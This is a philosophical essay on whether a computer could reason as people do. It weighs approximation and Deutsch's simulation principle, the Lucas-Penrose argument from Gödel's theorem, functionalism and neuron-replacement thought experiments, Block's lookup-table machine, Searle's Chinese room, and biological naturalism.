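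A computer can round off continuous quantities, as it does when engineers model the airflow over a wing. Brains are warm, and the jostling of their molecules adds noise to their voltages. If a train of thought depended on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage, this noise would disrupt it, and people couldn't reason. Rounding errors much smaller than the noise should therefore do no more harm than the noise does.

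Piccinini points out that approximation has limits too. In many complex systems, which are chaotic, tiny differences in starting conditions grow exponentially, so a simulation stays close to the real system for only a short time. He concludes that the claim that a computer can approximate every physical system is far from true on any standard strict enough to be interesting.

This is a serious problem for forecasting. No computer can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year. But a good weather model run for a year will still produce realistic fronts and storms, about as often as they really occur. In the same way, a simulated brain's thoughts might soon differ from the original's. The thoughts of two perfect copies of the original might also diverge if one copy were a fraction of a degree warmer. The argument requires a system that reasons as people do, not a prediction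 of what any one person will conclude.

Approximation would not help if the brain could compute something like the halting function, where each answer is either right or wrong. But for ordinary reasoning, I think approximation resolves most of the worry about exactness.

The second premise would also be true if a person could tell apart only a finite number of things in a lifetime. Piccinini notes that nothing in Turing's work establishes this, but noise in the senses makes it likely. An absurdly long but finite table could then list a response to every series of events that the person might experience, and a Turing machine can compute anything that fits in a finite table. Nobody could ever make the table, and even if somebody did, it would be an answer sheet, like the one that let a pupil write down 391 without multiplying. A computer that merely matches the brain's outputs may therefore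 give us no reason to believe the third premise, that whatever reproduces what the brain does is itself reasoning.

### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including anything on which someone could do an experiment. By "perfectly" he meant that, with the right program, no test of inputs and outputs could tell the computer apart from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the probabilities have to match. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) points out that the computer's internal processes can still be quite different from the original's.

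Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the case that people build on this principle, in order to attack it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes as accurately as anyone likes.

Physicalists will accept the first two steps. The third is part theorem and part conjecture. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine can't satisfy his principle in classical physics because of the problem with continuous quantities. He then described a universal quantum computer, whose memory elements can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space. Roughly, these are systems that can be fully described using a finite number of distinguishable states.

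He did not prove that brains, or any other things in nature, are like this, and he wrote that the question must stay open until physicists understand the universe better. In support, he cited work on black holes which implies that any closed surface can contain only a finite number of distinguishable states. For a surface the size of a human head, his formula gives roughly e to the power of 10⁶⁸ states.

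The general rules of quantum theory don't settle whether a computer can reproduce every physical process. The answer depends on which processes actually occur in nature. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* describes processes that fit those rules but would violate the Church-Turing thesis if anyone could carry them out. It adds that some natural processes may need an infinite-dimensional state space, and that nobody has shown that a finite system can simulate all of these well.

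An ordinary, or classical, computer could do the same work as a quantum one, but perhaps not in a reasonable time. According to *Quantum gravity computers*, a classical computer can simulate any finite-dimensional quantum system to arbitrary accuracy, but the time needed generally grows exponentially with the size of the system. Each extra two-state particle can double how many numbers the computer must track. Simulating 300 such particles could require tracking more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

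Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues for the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute whatever nature can. Fox reasons that if quantum mechanics underlies everything, quantum computers can simulate everything, and Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, even if slowly. The weak point is the premise that quantum mechanics underlies everything, because physicists don't yet have an agreed quantum theory of gravity.

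Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They are right, but scientists sensibly rely on many principles that are not theorems either. Present physics makes it likely that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, so a physicalist who denies this ought to have some positive reason to think that brains do something no computer can. Landgrebe and Smith's main complaint is that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain, which concerns the fourth premise.

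### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks he has such a reason. He believes that the brain is physical and that mathematicians use it to do things no program could do. His argument develops one that the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published in 1961.

Both start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true if and only if F has no proof of it. If F did prove G, it would also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

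The argument against computers goes like this:

1. Suppose that some program can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The program's results are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So she can establish a truth that the program can't, which contradicts the first step.

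Adding G to the program as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument, is to the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning proves only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured everything she can do in arithmetic would probably be enormously complicated, and she would have no way of establishing that it was consistent. Feeling sure wouldn't be enough, since Gottlob Frege was sure of the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they were inconsistent.

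Lucas answered in a 1996 talk, which Anand quotes at length in *The Mechanist's Challenge*. He said that we needn't take a program seriously as a model of the mind unless the person offering it vouches for its consistency. If they do, Lucas can conclude that G is true. But a program could accurately model someone's mathematical ability even if nobody could vouch for its consistency. It might also be inconsistent, as people sometimes are. Turing thought the obvious way round Gödel's theorem was to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be infallible.

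The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." The rest of us can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that our minds are of a different kind from his.

Penrose saw that consistency was the difficulty. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), his basic conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) was that mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound procedure to find out what is true. A sound procedure is one that yields only truths. Mathematicians might still use a procedure that is sound but that they can't know to be sound, or one that is slightly unsound. Penrose thought both unlikely, and he offered a second argument to avoid relying on that judgement.

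Suppose I am a formal system F, and I know my own methods are sound. Then I know that F is sound. F′, the system we get by adding the assumption "I am F" to F, is also sound, so its Gödel sentence must be true. I worked this out from the assumption that I am F, so F′ ought to be able to prove it. But no consistent system can prove its own Gödel sentence, so I can't be F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the trouble comes from assuming that I know my own methods are sound, which leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a computer. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports the logician Peter Koellner's view that the argument's logical problems probably can't be fixed, even if we grant that human reasoning is sound.

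Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. As *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains, he thought that either the human mind is infinitely superior to any Turing machine or some truths of arithmetic are absolutely unprovable. He believed the first, but he didn't think his theorem alone proved it. Lucas and Penrose need to rule out the second possibility, and they haven't found a way to do so.

If Penrose were right, we would also need new physics. Ordinary quantum effects in the brain wouldn't be enough, because a Turing machine can compute every function on whole numbers that Deutsch's quantum computer can. Penrose therefore looks to a future theory of quantum gravity, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that the relevant events happen in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Nobody has yet found a process, in the brain or anywhere else, that a computer couldn't simulate.

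Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, rejects Lucas and Penrose's assumption that formal systems can't prove their own consistency. Arithmetic is consistent if no finite series of formulas is a proof that 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any finite series of formulas and constructs a proof, within arithmetic, that the series isn't a proof of 0 = 1. He shows that arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem, because arithmetic still can't prove the single general sentence that logicians normally use to express its consistency. Artemov considers that sentence stronger than consistency requires.

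The result is ingenious, but I wouldn't base the case against Penrose on it. Artemov acknowledges that a trick procedure could pass the same formal test, so we also have to judge whether the reasoning behind a procedure is genuine. Lucas could also still point to G, which the system can't prove. Putnam's reply is simpler and doesn't depend on Artemov's result.

### Proofs by machine

Computers have now proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but this doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose. Lucas never denied that a machine could prove many theorems, including hard ones. He claimed that for each consistent machine there is at least one truth that it can't prove and we can, and a machine that has proved a thousand new theorems still has a Gödel sentence. When a computer checks a proof line by line, the result is a theorem of some formal system, which is what Lucas expected machines to produce.

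Computers can also handle the reasoning that Lucas thought put us ahead of them. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A program that works in standard set theory can also prove the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic, because set theory is strong enough to prove that arithmetic is consistent. A mathematician does much the same when she "sees" that the sentence is true. She relies on stronger assumptions, and she can't prove those consistent without relying on still stronger ones.

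Machine-made proofs do weaken the case for exotic physics in the brain. Penrose took mathematical understanding to be the clearest example of something that computation couldn't explain. If a program on ordinary chips can find a proof that experts had missed, then finding such proofs doesn't require anything non-computable. Penrose could reply that the program finds them without understanding them. He may be right, but he would no longer be objecting to the second premise. He would be granting that a computer can reproduce what mathematicians achieve and denying that reproducing it amounts to reasoning.

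## Is the right organisation enough for reasoning?

Functionalists make the main case for the third premise of the four-step argument, which is that anything that reproduces what the brain does when a person reasons is itself reasoning. If they are right about mental states, and reasoning is a pattern of such states causing one another, then anything that has this pattern is reasoning, whatever it is made of.

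### What makes a state the belief that it is raining

A functionalist definition of the belief that it is raining would include facts like these:

- **Causes.** Seeing drops on the window or hearing them on the roof usually brings the belief about.
- **Links to other states.** Together with the belief that rain wets the streets, it usually produces the belief that the streets are wet.
- **Effects.** Together with a wish to stay dry, it usually makes a person pick up an umbrella.

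This looks circular, because the definition mentions a wish to stay dry, and a definition of that wish would have to mention beliefs about rain. David Lewis avoided the circularity by using a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. We write down everything we know about how the states interact, then replace each mental term with a letter. In a simple case, the result is that there are states w, x, y and z such that rain on the window usually causes x, x and y together usually cause z, and x and w together usually make the person pick up an umbrella. To believe that it is raining is to be in a state that fills the place of x. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that this removes the mental words from the definition but keeps the words for inputs and outputs. A rain sensor wired to a robot arm might come close to satisfying these three clauses, so a serious definition would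 need thousands.

Putnam (1967) gave an earlier version in *The Nature of Mental States*, where he proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". His model was a Turing machine with senses and limbs, whose table of rules gives the probability of each next state instead of fixing it. A turnstile that takes two coins shows how a table of rules can define a state. In state 1, a coin moves the turnstile to state 2 and the gate stays shut. In state 2, a coin opens the gate and returns the turnstile to state 1. Being in state 2 means only that one more coin will open the gate, so the turnstile could use either a raised lever or an electric charge to record the first coin.

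In the simplest form of this theory, a mental state is the total state of the machine. The machine is in only one total state at a time, but people are in many mental states at once. If two people both think it is raining but only one of them wants tea, their total states differ, and it is hard to explain in terms of total states what they have in common. Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong avoided this problem by giving each mental state its own causal role.

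Lewis and Armstrong also disagreed with Putnam about what a belief is. Putnam identified a mental state with the functional state itself. Lewis and Armstrong held that a belief is whatever state fills the functional role. In humans that is presumably a brain state, so they could agree with identity theorists about people and still allow that something else fills the role in a Martian or a computer.

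### Octopuses and mainframes

Putnam's argument against the identity theory was that mental states are multiply realisable. An identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that every creature in a given mental state shares. *Putnam on identity theory* reproduces a passage in which Putnam wrote that a single exception would refute the theory, such as a mental description that fits both a mammal and an octopus but corresponds to different physical states in each. Hunger is a plausible example. Octopus brains evolved separately from ours and have a very different layout, yet octopuses get hungry. A functionalist will say that hungry animals share a state that is caused by lack of food and makes them look for it.

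The identity theorist can reply that mammal hunger and octopus hunger are different states, much as philosophers often take temperature to be one physical property in a gas and another in a plasma. But then she has to explain why both states count as hunger, which is hard to do without mentioning the role they share. Another reply is that neuroscientists learn a great deal about human brains by studying other animals, which suggests that the same mental states have fewer physical realisations in nature than Putnam supposed.

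If Putnam is right about octopuses, his example counts against the view that hunger requires a mammal's brain. But octopuses have neurons, so the example doesn't show that hunger, or reasoning, can occur without living cells.

There is no such doubt about computation. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) describes how the Soviet Union and its allies copied the IBM System/360, a family of mainframes that came onto the market in 1965. By 1971 they had produced the first of their own machines, which could run software written for IBM's. Some of the hardware was quite unlike the original, and one model combined features that no single IBM model had. If the brain reasons by running something like a program, silicon could presumably run it too. But the claim that the brain reasons this way is computationalism, which a critic of the third premise may well reject.

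### Replacing the neurons one at a time

A more direct argument starts with someone who can certainly reason and replaces the material of her brain a little at a time. Several philosophers had discussed the idea before *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) worked it out in detail. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron with a silicon chip. Sensors on the chip pick up the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have received, and the chip computes how the neuron would have responded and sends the right signals to the neighbouring cells. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons are left. If the brain's other cells, the glia, affect how it processes information, the surgeons replace those as well.

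The argument assumes that each chip does everything its neuron would have done that matters to the rest of the brain. This must include the slow changes by which people learn, or the patient would soon start to differ from her old self. Nobody knows how to make such a chip, and if neurons do something that no computer can calculate, nobody ever will. Chalmers replies that this wouldn't count against his principle, because the principle is about systems with the same organisation and a silicon brain would then not be one of them. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is consistent with only systems made of neurons and similar cells being conscious. So a person could accept the third premise, that the right organisation is enough for a mind, but reject the second because she thinks that no computer will ever have a mind.

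Suppose the chips work. If physicalism is true, the patient's behaviour won't change, because every part of her brain sends the same signals as before and, as Masley puts it, no immaterial soul swoops in to notice the difference. She wakes up, remembers that it rained, says the streets must be wet and chooses the same shoes. The steps in between also stay the same. Her memory of the rain still combines with what she knows about streets, and she would still change her mind if a neighbour told her the rain had missed their part of town.

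Functionalism implies that she is still reasoning. Anyone who disagrees has to say when she stopped. It is hard to believe that a single neuron made the difference, but the alternative is that her reasoning faded gradually while she went on solving problems as well as ever.

In 1992 Searle considered a stranger outcome of replacing a patient's neurons with chips. The patient finds that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly telling the doctors that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could be having these horrified thoughts. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if none had been replaced, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the thoughts.

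That seems right, but an identity theorist can say that the patient loses her old thoughts without gaining new ones. Her beliefs disappear along with her neurons, until all that remains is a system that behaves as if it had beliefs. The thought experiment doesn't refute this view, but it does make it unattractive, because we could still predict and explain everything the patient does by what she believes and wants, as well as we could before the operation.

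Chalmers was mainly interested in experience, and his argument about it needs a further premise. He imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. If Joe's experience is fading, he may see only pale pink while he exclaims at the bright red uniforms and sincerely judges that they look bright. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a conscious, rational being whose mind is working properly could be so wrong about his own experience. This premise is plausible, but it concerns how well people know their own experience, and it does not follow from physicalism or from a functionalist account of reasoning. Even with this premise, the argument is compatible with Chalmers's own dualism about experience.

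### Does physicalism lead to functionalism?

Masley thinks that physicalism "seems to imply functionalism", and he argues for this with the neuron-by-neuron replacement. He imagines looking at a tree after surgeons have replaced one of his neurons. He would expect to say so if part of his view had gone blank or dim, but he says "I see a tree" exactly as before. Since he trusts his present reports about his experience, he thinks he should trust that one too.

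Physicalism supports only the claim that the person whose neurons are replaced would say the same words. Inferring the same mental states from those words requires trusting his report, and a physicalist can refuse to trust it, as identity theorists do, at least once enough neurons have been replaced. They may be wrong, but they aren't contradicting physicalism, so physicalism doesn't imply functionalism. It does remove one rival to functionalism by ruling out immaterial souls.

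Masley also concludes that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a human mind probably has the same mental states. The thought experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the surgeons preserved the brain's internal organisation as well as the patient's behaviour. We can't infer anything from it about a system with the same behaviour but a completely different organisation.

### A machine that looks up its answers

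Block (1981) described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keeps those that read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record all these conversations in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on.

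The machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster because it only looks things up. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of just 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table that stored a single reply to each remark would have to allow only for what the interrogator might say. If half the words are the interrogator's, that still leaves 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's own estimate partly allows for that by counting only meaningful sentences. He assumes 10¹⁵ of them, each 20 words long, and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

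Block replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just meant being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, even an imaginary machine with that ability would have to be intelligent.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block's opponents could use this idea to amend their definition, and call a system intelligent if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. Daniel Dennett told Block that he accepted a definition like this. Block points out that anyone who accepts it has conceded his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

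Another objection is that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block answers that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine, as a child's does to the child. He compares his own machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. However well the man plays, the games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

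Most functionalists can agree with Block about this machine, because they think a mind requires more than the right behaviour. In a person, a single belief that it is raining leads her to take an umbrella, close the window, expect wet streets and answer "yes" when asked whether it is raining. The machine has a separate recording for each conversation about rain and no single state with all these effects, so it has nothing to take the place of x in Lewis's definition. The example refutes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, but it does not refute functionalism.

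Because the table would be impossibly large, behaviour is also better evidence than Block's example might suggest. Any real machine that can talk sensibly for hours on unexpected subjects must use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. A short chat is much weaker evidence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

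### Same answers, different workings

Even if a machine isn't using a lookup table, it could be using any of many other processes. Guest and colleagues argue that multiple realisability makes this a serious problem for scientists who use artificial neural networks to explain the brain. These scientists often test a network by how well it matches human answers or predicts brain recordings. But if minds are computers, as many of them believe, the same outputs could come from many different procedures running on many different physical systems. The Soviet machines, for example, ran IBM's programs on different circuits. So we can't conclude from matching outputs that the inner process is the same.

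This is logically correct, and it is awkward for anyone who uses multiple realisability to argue that machines can think and then treats human-like answers as proof that a machine thinks *in the way* people do. An answer is weaker evidence of how it was produced when more processes could have produced it.

Guest and colleagues go further and call correlations "utterly misleading" for anyone who thinks the mind is a computer. They point out that two identical laptops can display different things, while a laptop and a tiny single-board computer can play the same video. These examples show that a correlation proves little by itself, but it can still be evidence. If two pupils both get 28 for 19 + 19 and both get 51 for 36 + 25, we have good reason to think both are forgetting to carry. Mistakes like these, and how long each problem takes, can rule out many procedures that would give the same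 correct answers.

A machine whose workings differ from ours might still be reasoning. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works on quite different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that *some* inner workings, like those of his table machine, are too simple for intelligence. He admits he can't say exactly what this missing "richness" is.

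### Simulated storms and simulated sums

A simulation represents a process, and an instance is a case of it. A simulated storm wets nobody, but if a computer simulates a pocket calculator that is adding 17 and 23, the result is 40, and that really is the sum. The simulated calculator is as useful as a plastic one. (Ross would say that neither of them adds, but his objection applies to every machine and not especially to simulations.)

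A storm has to involve air and water, but a sum can be done with anything that can stand for numbers, as long as the steps lead from those numbers to the right total.

A process can be multiply realisable and still be like a storm, in that simulating it does not produce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) illustrates functionalism with mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice might count as one. A mousetrap can work by a spring or by glue, but a simulated mousetrap catches no mice. A simulation of a process is an instance of that process only if the inputs and outputs are as independent of material as the mechanism is.

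Reasoning seems more like addition, in that a simulation of it can produce a real result. Reasoning starts and ends with beliefs, and a person can take in the same premises by hearing, sight or touch. If a simulated mathematician finds a proof, other mathematicians can check it and use it. Masley (2026) makes a related point about words in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. Only people and animals once lifted things, and "computer" was once a job title, but nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift or that a laptop doesn't really compute.

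Producing a real answer isn't enough, though, because the pupil with the answer sheet also ends up with the right number. The simulated calculator is a calculator because it goes through steps that count as adding. A simulated reasoner would have to go through steps that count as reasoning, and functionalists and their critics disagree about whether any steps in a computer do. The comparison with sums shows how a simulation could be an instance of the thing simulated, but it can't show that simulated reasoning is reasoning.

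Whether a computer reasons may also depend on what it simulates. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you will say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He suggests that when you are doing philosophy, the computer is only calculating paths. He has similar doubts about a robot that contains a description of your psychology. When asked to name its favourite philosopher, the robot works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus" and makes that sound. Block says that manipulating descriptions of your thoughts is not obviously thinking. However, he accepts that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and thinks the test is whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

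An ordinary computer is less clearly able to pass that test than the neuron-replacement story suggests. In the story, each chip is a separate object that acts on its neighbours, whereas in a conventional computer a few processors update a huge number of stored values in turn. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, one each, and then taking over one another's work until a single person does all of it and keeps a written record of every neuron's state. He argues that if the marks on paper still affect one another in the same pattern, the organisation is still there, and so is the mind. The mind would belong to the whole system, and the person doing the paperwork need not share its thoughts.

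## Can a physicalist deny that a computer could reason?

John Searle thought that such paperwork would produce no thoughts beyond those of the person doing it. A biological naturalist like him can accept that reasoning is physical and that a computer could calculate everything a brain will do, but still deny that the computer would be reasoning.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, though the story leaves this out. The program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people in AI concluded that the program literally understood the story.

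Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines running such a program by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and he follows English rules for which shapes to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside treat one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and what he hands out as answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand the story. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

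In his 1990 article, Searle set out the argument in steps, roughly like this:

1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Thoughts have content. The belief that it is raining is about rain.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not, by itself, enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not, by itself, enough for having thoughts.

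Searle offers the Chinese room as evidence that manipulating symbols by their shapes according to rules isn't enough to give them content. He adds that brains produce thoughts, so anything else that produces them must have causal powers equal to a brain's in this respect. This doesn't limit thought to neurons. Martians with a different chemistry might think, and Searle compares the question to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Since he counts brains as machines, he says that *only* a machine could think.

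These four steps are about meaning, or "intentionality" (the way a thought is *about* something), and not about consciousness. The argument affects reasoning because a person who reasons starts from beliefs, and if a computer's symbols have no content, it has no belief that it rained to start from. Searle doesn't deny that a computer could reach the same results. He says his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

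### Who or what might understand Chinese

Searle tried the idea out on AI researchers and labelled their replies by university. The **systems reply**, from Berkeley, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

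But a system could be inside a person without its thoughts being his. Suppose someone asks the man in English whether he likes hamburgers, and he says yes. When he is asked the same question in Chinese, he may follow the rules and write that he has never liked them, and he may write the same next week. The answers in the two languages come from separate memories and tastes. The man's honest report that he doesn't understand Chinese is therefore poor evidence about whether whatever produces the Chinese answers understands it.

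The scale of the work is also a reason to be careful with an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a book. A large language model with a trillion parameters may need about two trillion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 60,000 years to produce that token. This doesn't refute Searle, whose argument is about any program at any speed.

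Searle has a better answer than the one about memorising. He says that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only a rule that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". He also complains that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. That complaint is weak, since stomachs can't answer questions about stories. The point about hamburgers is more serious, because a person who understands the English word can go and get a hamburger.

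According to the **robot reply**, which Searle heard at Yale, the computer would have that ability if it were put in a robot with a television camera and arms, because its symbols would then have the right connections to real hamburgers. Searle observes that this reply already concedes that thought depends on more than the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

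Jerry Fodor replied in a commentary on the article that Searle had shown only that one odd kind of connection, with a man in the middle of it, doesn't give symbols meaning, and that other kinds might. Fodor's point is a good one, but his side still has to say which connections do give symbols meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. For the four-step argument, Searle's concession matters more than his rejoinder, because a computer that controls a robot is still a computer.

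The **brain simulator reply** comes closest to the argument's third premise. Suppose the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story, instead of containing facts about restaurants. Searle finds this an odd proposal from AI researchers, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He imagines the man operating a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons). The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answer comes out. Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese, and neither do the pipes or the man and pipes together. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not their power to produce thoughts.

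Searle doesn't say what this power consists of, beyond calling it a matter for science. This is a gap in his argument, because the story about replacing neurons with chips makes it hard to see what a neuron could contribute to thinking besides the signals it passes. He admits that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had thoughts. But he would drop this assumption if he learned that a formal program explained everything the robot did.

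Searle also compares simulated understanding to a simulated fire, which burns nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a paper on consciousness, objects that such comparisons assume a mind is like a storm, which a computer can only simulate, rather than like a sum, which it can do. The same objection applies to reasoning. But Searle wouldn't even grant that a computer does arithmetic as people do. He says it prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" but has no idea that "4" means 4. Unlike Ross, he didn't extend this to every physical process, since he thought that brains can add.

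### Biological naturalism today

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He distinguishes consciousness, which is about whether being a system feels like anything, from intelligence, which is about what the system can do. He lists reasoning, planning and language as examples of intelligence.

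Part of his case is that engineers design computers so that the same software will run on different hardware, but nobody who looks inside a brain finds such a division. Some neurons, for instance, seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same event both sends a signal and maintains the cell. If what a brain does depends this closely on what it is made of, we can't assume that silicon could do the same.

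The positive part of Seth's argument starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its wrong guesses. Some of these guesses are about the body itself and help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. He traces the regulation down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts. A computer produces outputs but, like a car factory, doesn't produce itself. If consciousness arises from this self-maintenance, a conscious machine would have to be "in some relevant sense alive", though not necessarily carbon-based.

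Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's focus on biology but rejects his emphasis on prediction. A male funnel-web spider that stays in his den will meet few surprises, but he has to leave and take risks to find a mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea at better or worse times, but never register the result. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action is for getting things done, and that prediction serves action, not the reverse. This weakens Seth's account of how life is connected to experience, but a biological naturalist could look for another.

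Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that the features Seth describes belong only to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems, some chips already work with continuous changes instead of discrete steps, and if self-maintenance is useful to animals, it may be useful in machines too. The biological naturalist then has two unattractive options: accept a theory that may soon count some machines as alive, or keep falling back on whichever features of life engineers haven't yet copied. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, goes further and says it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

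None of this is an argument against machine reasoning. Seth says that because intelligence is broadly about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence. Computers play chess, or a version of it, even if they lack a human understanding of the game. He leaves open the possibility that some kinds of intelligence depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough. But that would be a reason to doubt the second premise, that a computer can reproduce what the brain does.

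In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sorts biological naturalists into two groups. Some think that computers, at least of familiar designs, can't achieve some important kind of functional sophistication. Others think that a computer could match us in every psychologically important way and still not be conscious. He objects that the second group has to deny that consciousness plays any important part in thinking. Whether or not that objection is good, the second group's view gives them no reason to deny that machines can reason, since it allows that a computer could do all the cognitive work we do. The first group may have a reason, but they need to say what computers can't do and why reasoning requires it.

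### Energy and chemistry

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), Paul Thagard argues that thinking depends on its material in a way that functionalists have ignored. He reasons that real information processing, including thinking and computation, requires energy, and that energy depends on material substrates.

This argument does not refute functionalism. It shows that a thinker must be made of something that can supply energy, which functionalists accept. They claim only that more than one material will do. Similarly, every car needs a source of energy, but some run on petrol and others on batteries.

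Energy does help explain why brains are as they are. An animal whose brain needed as much power as a small town would starve, and one that took a week to recognise a leopard would probably be killed. Seth makes a more specific argument using Geoffrey Hinton's related idea of "mortal computation". Software gives the same result on any machine only if errors are continually corrected, so that each 1 stays a 1, and this correction uses energy. Since brains use energy very efficiently, Seth infers that if they compute at all, their computations are probably inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them, and would end when it dies.

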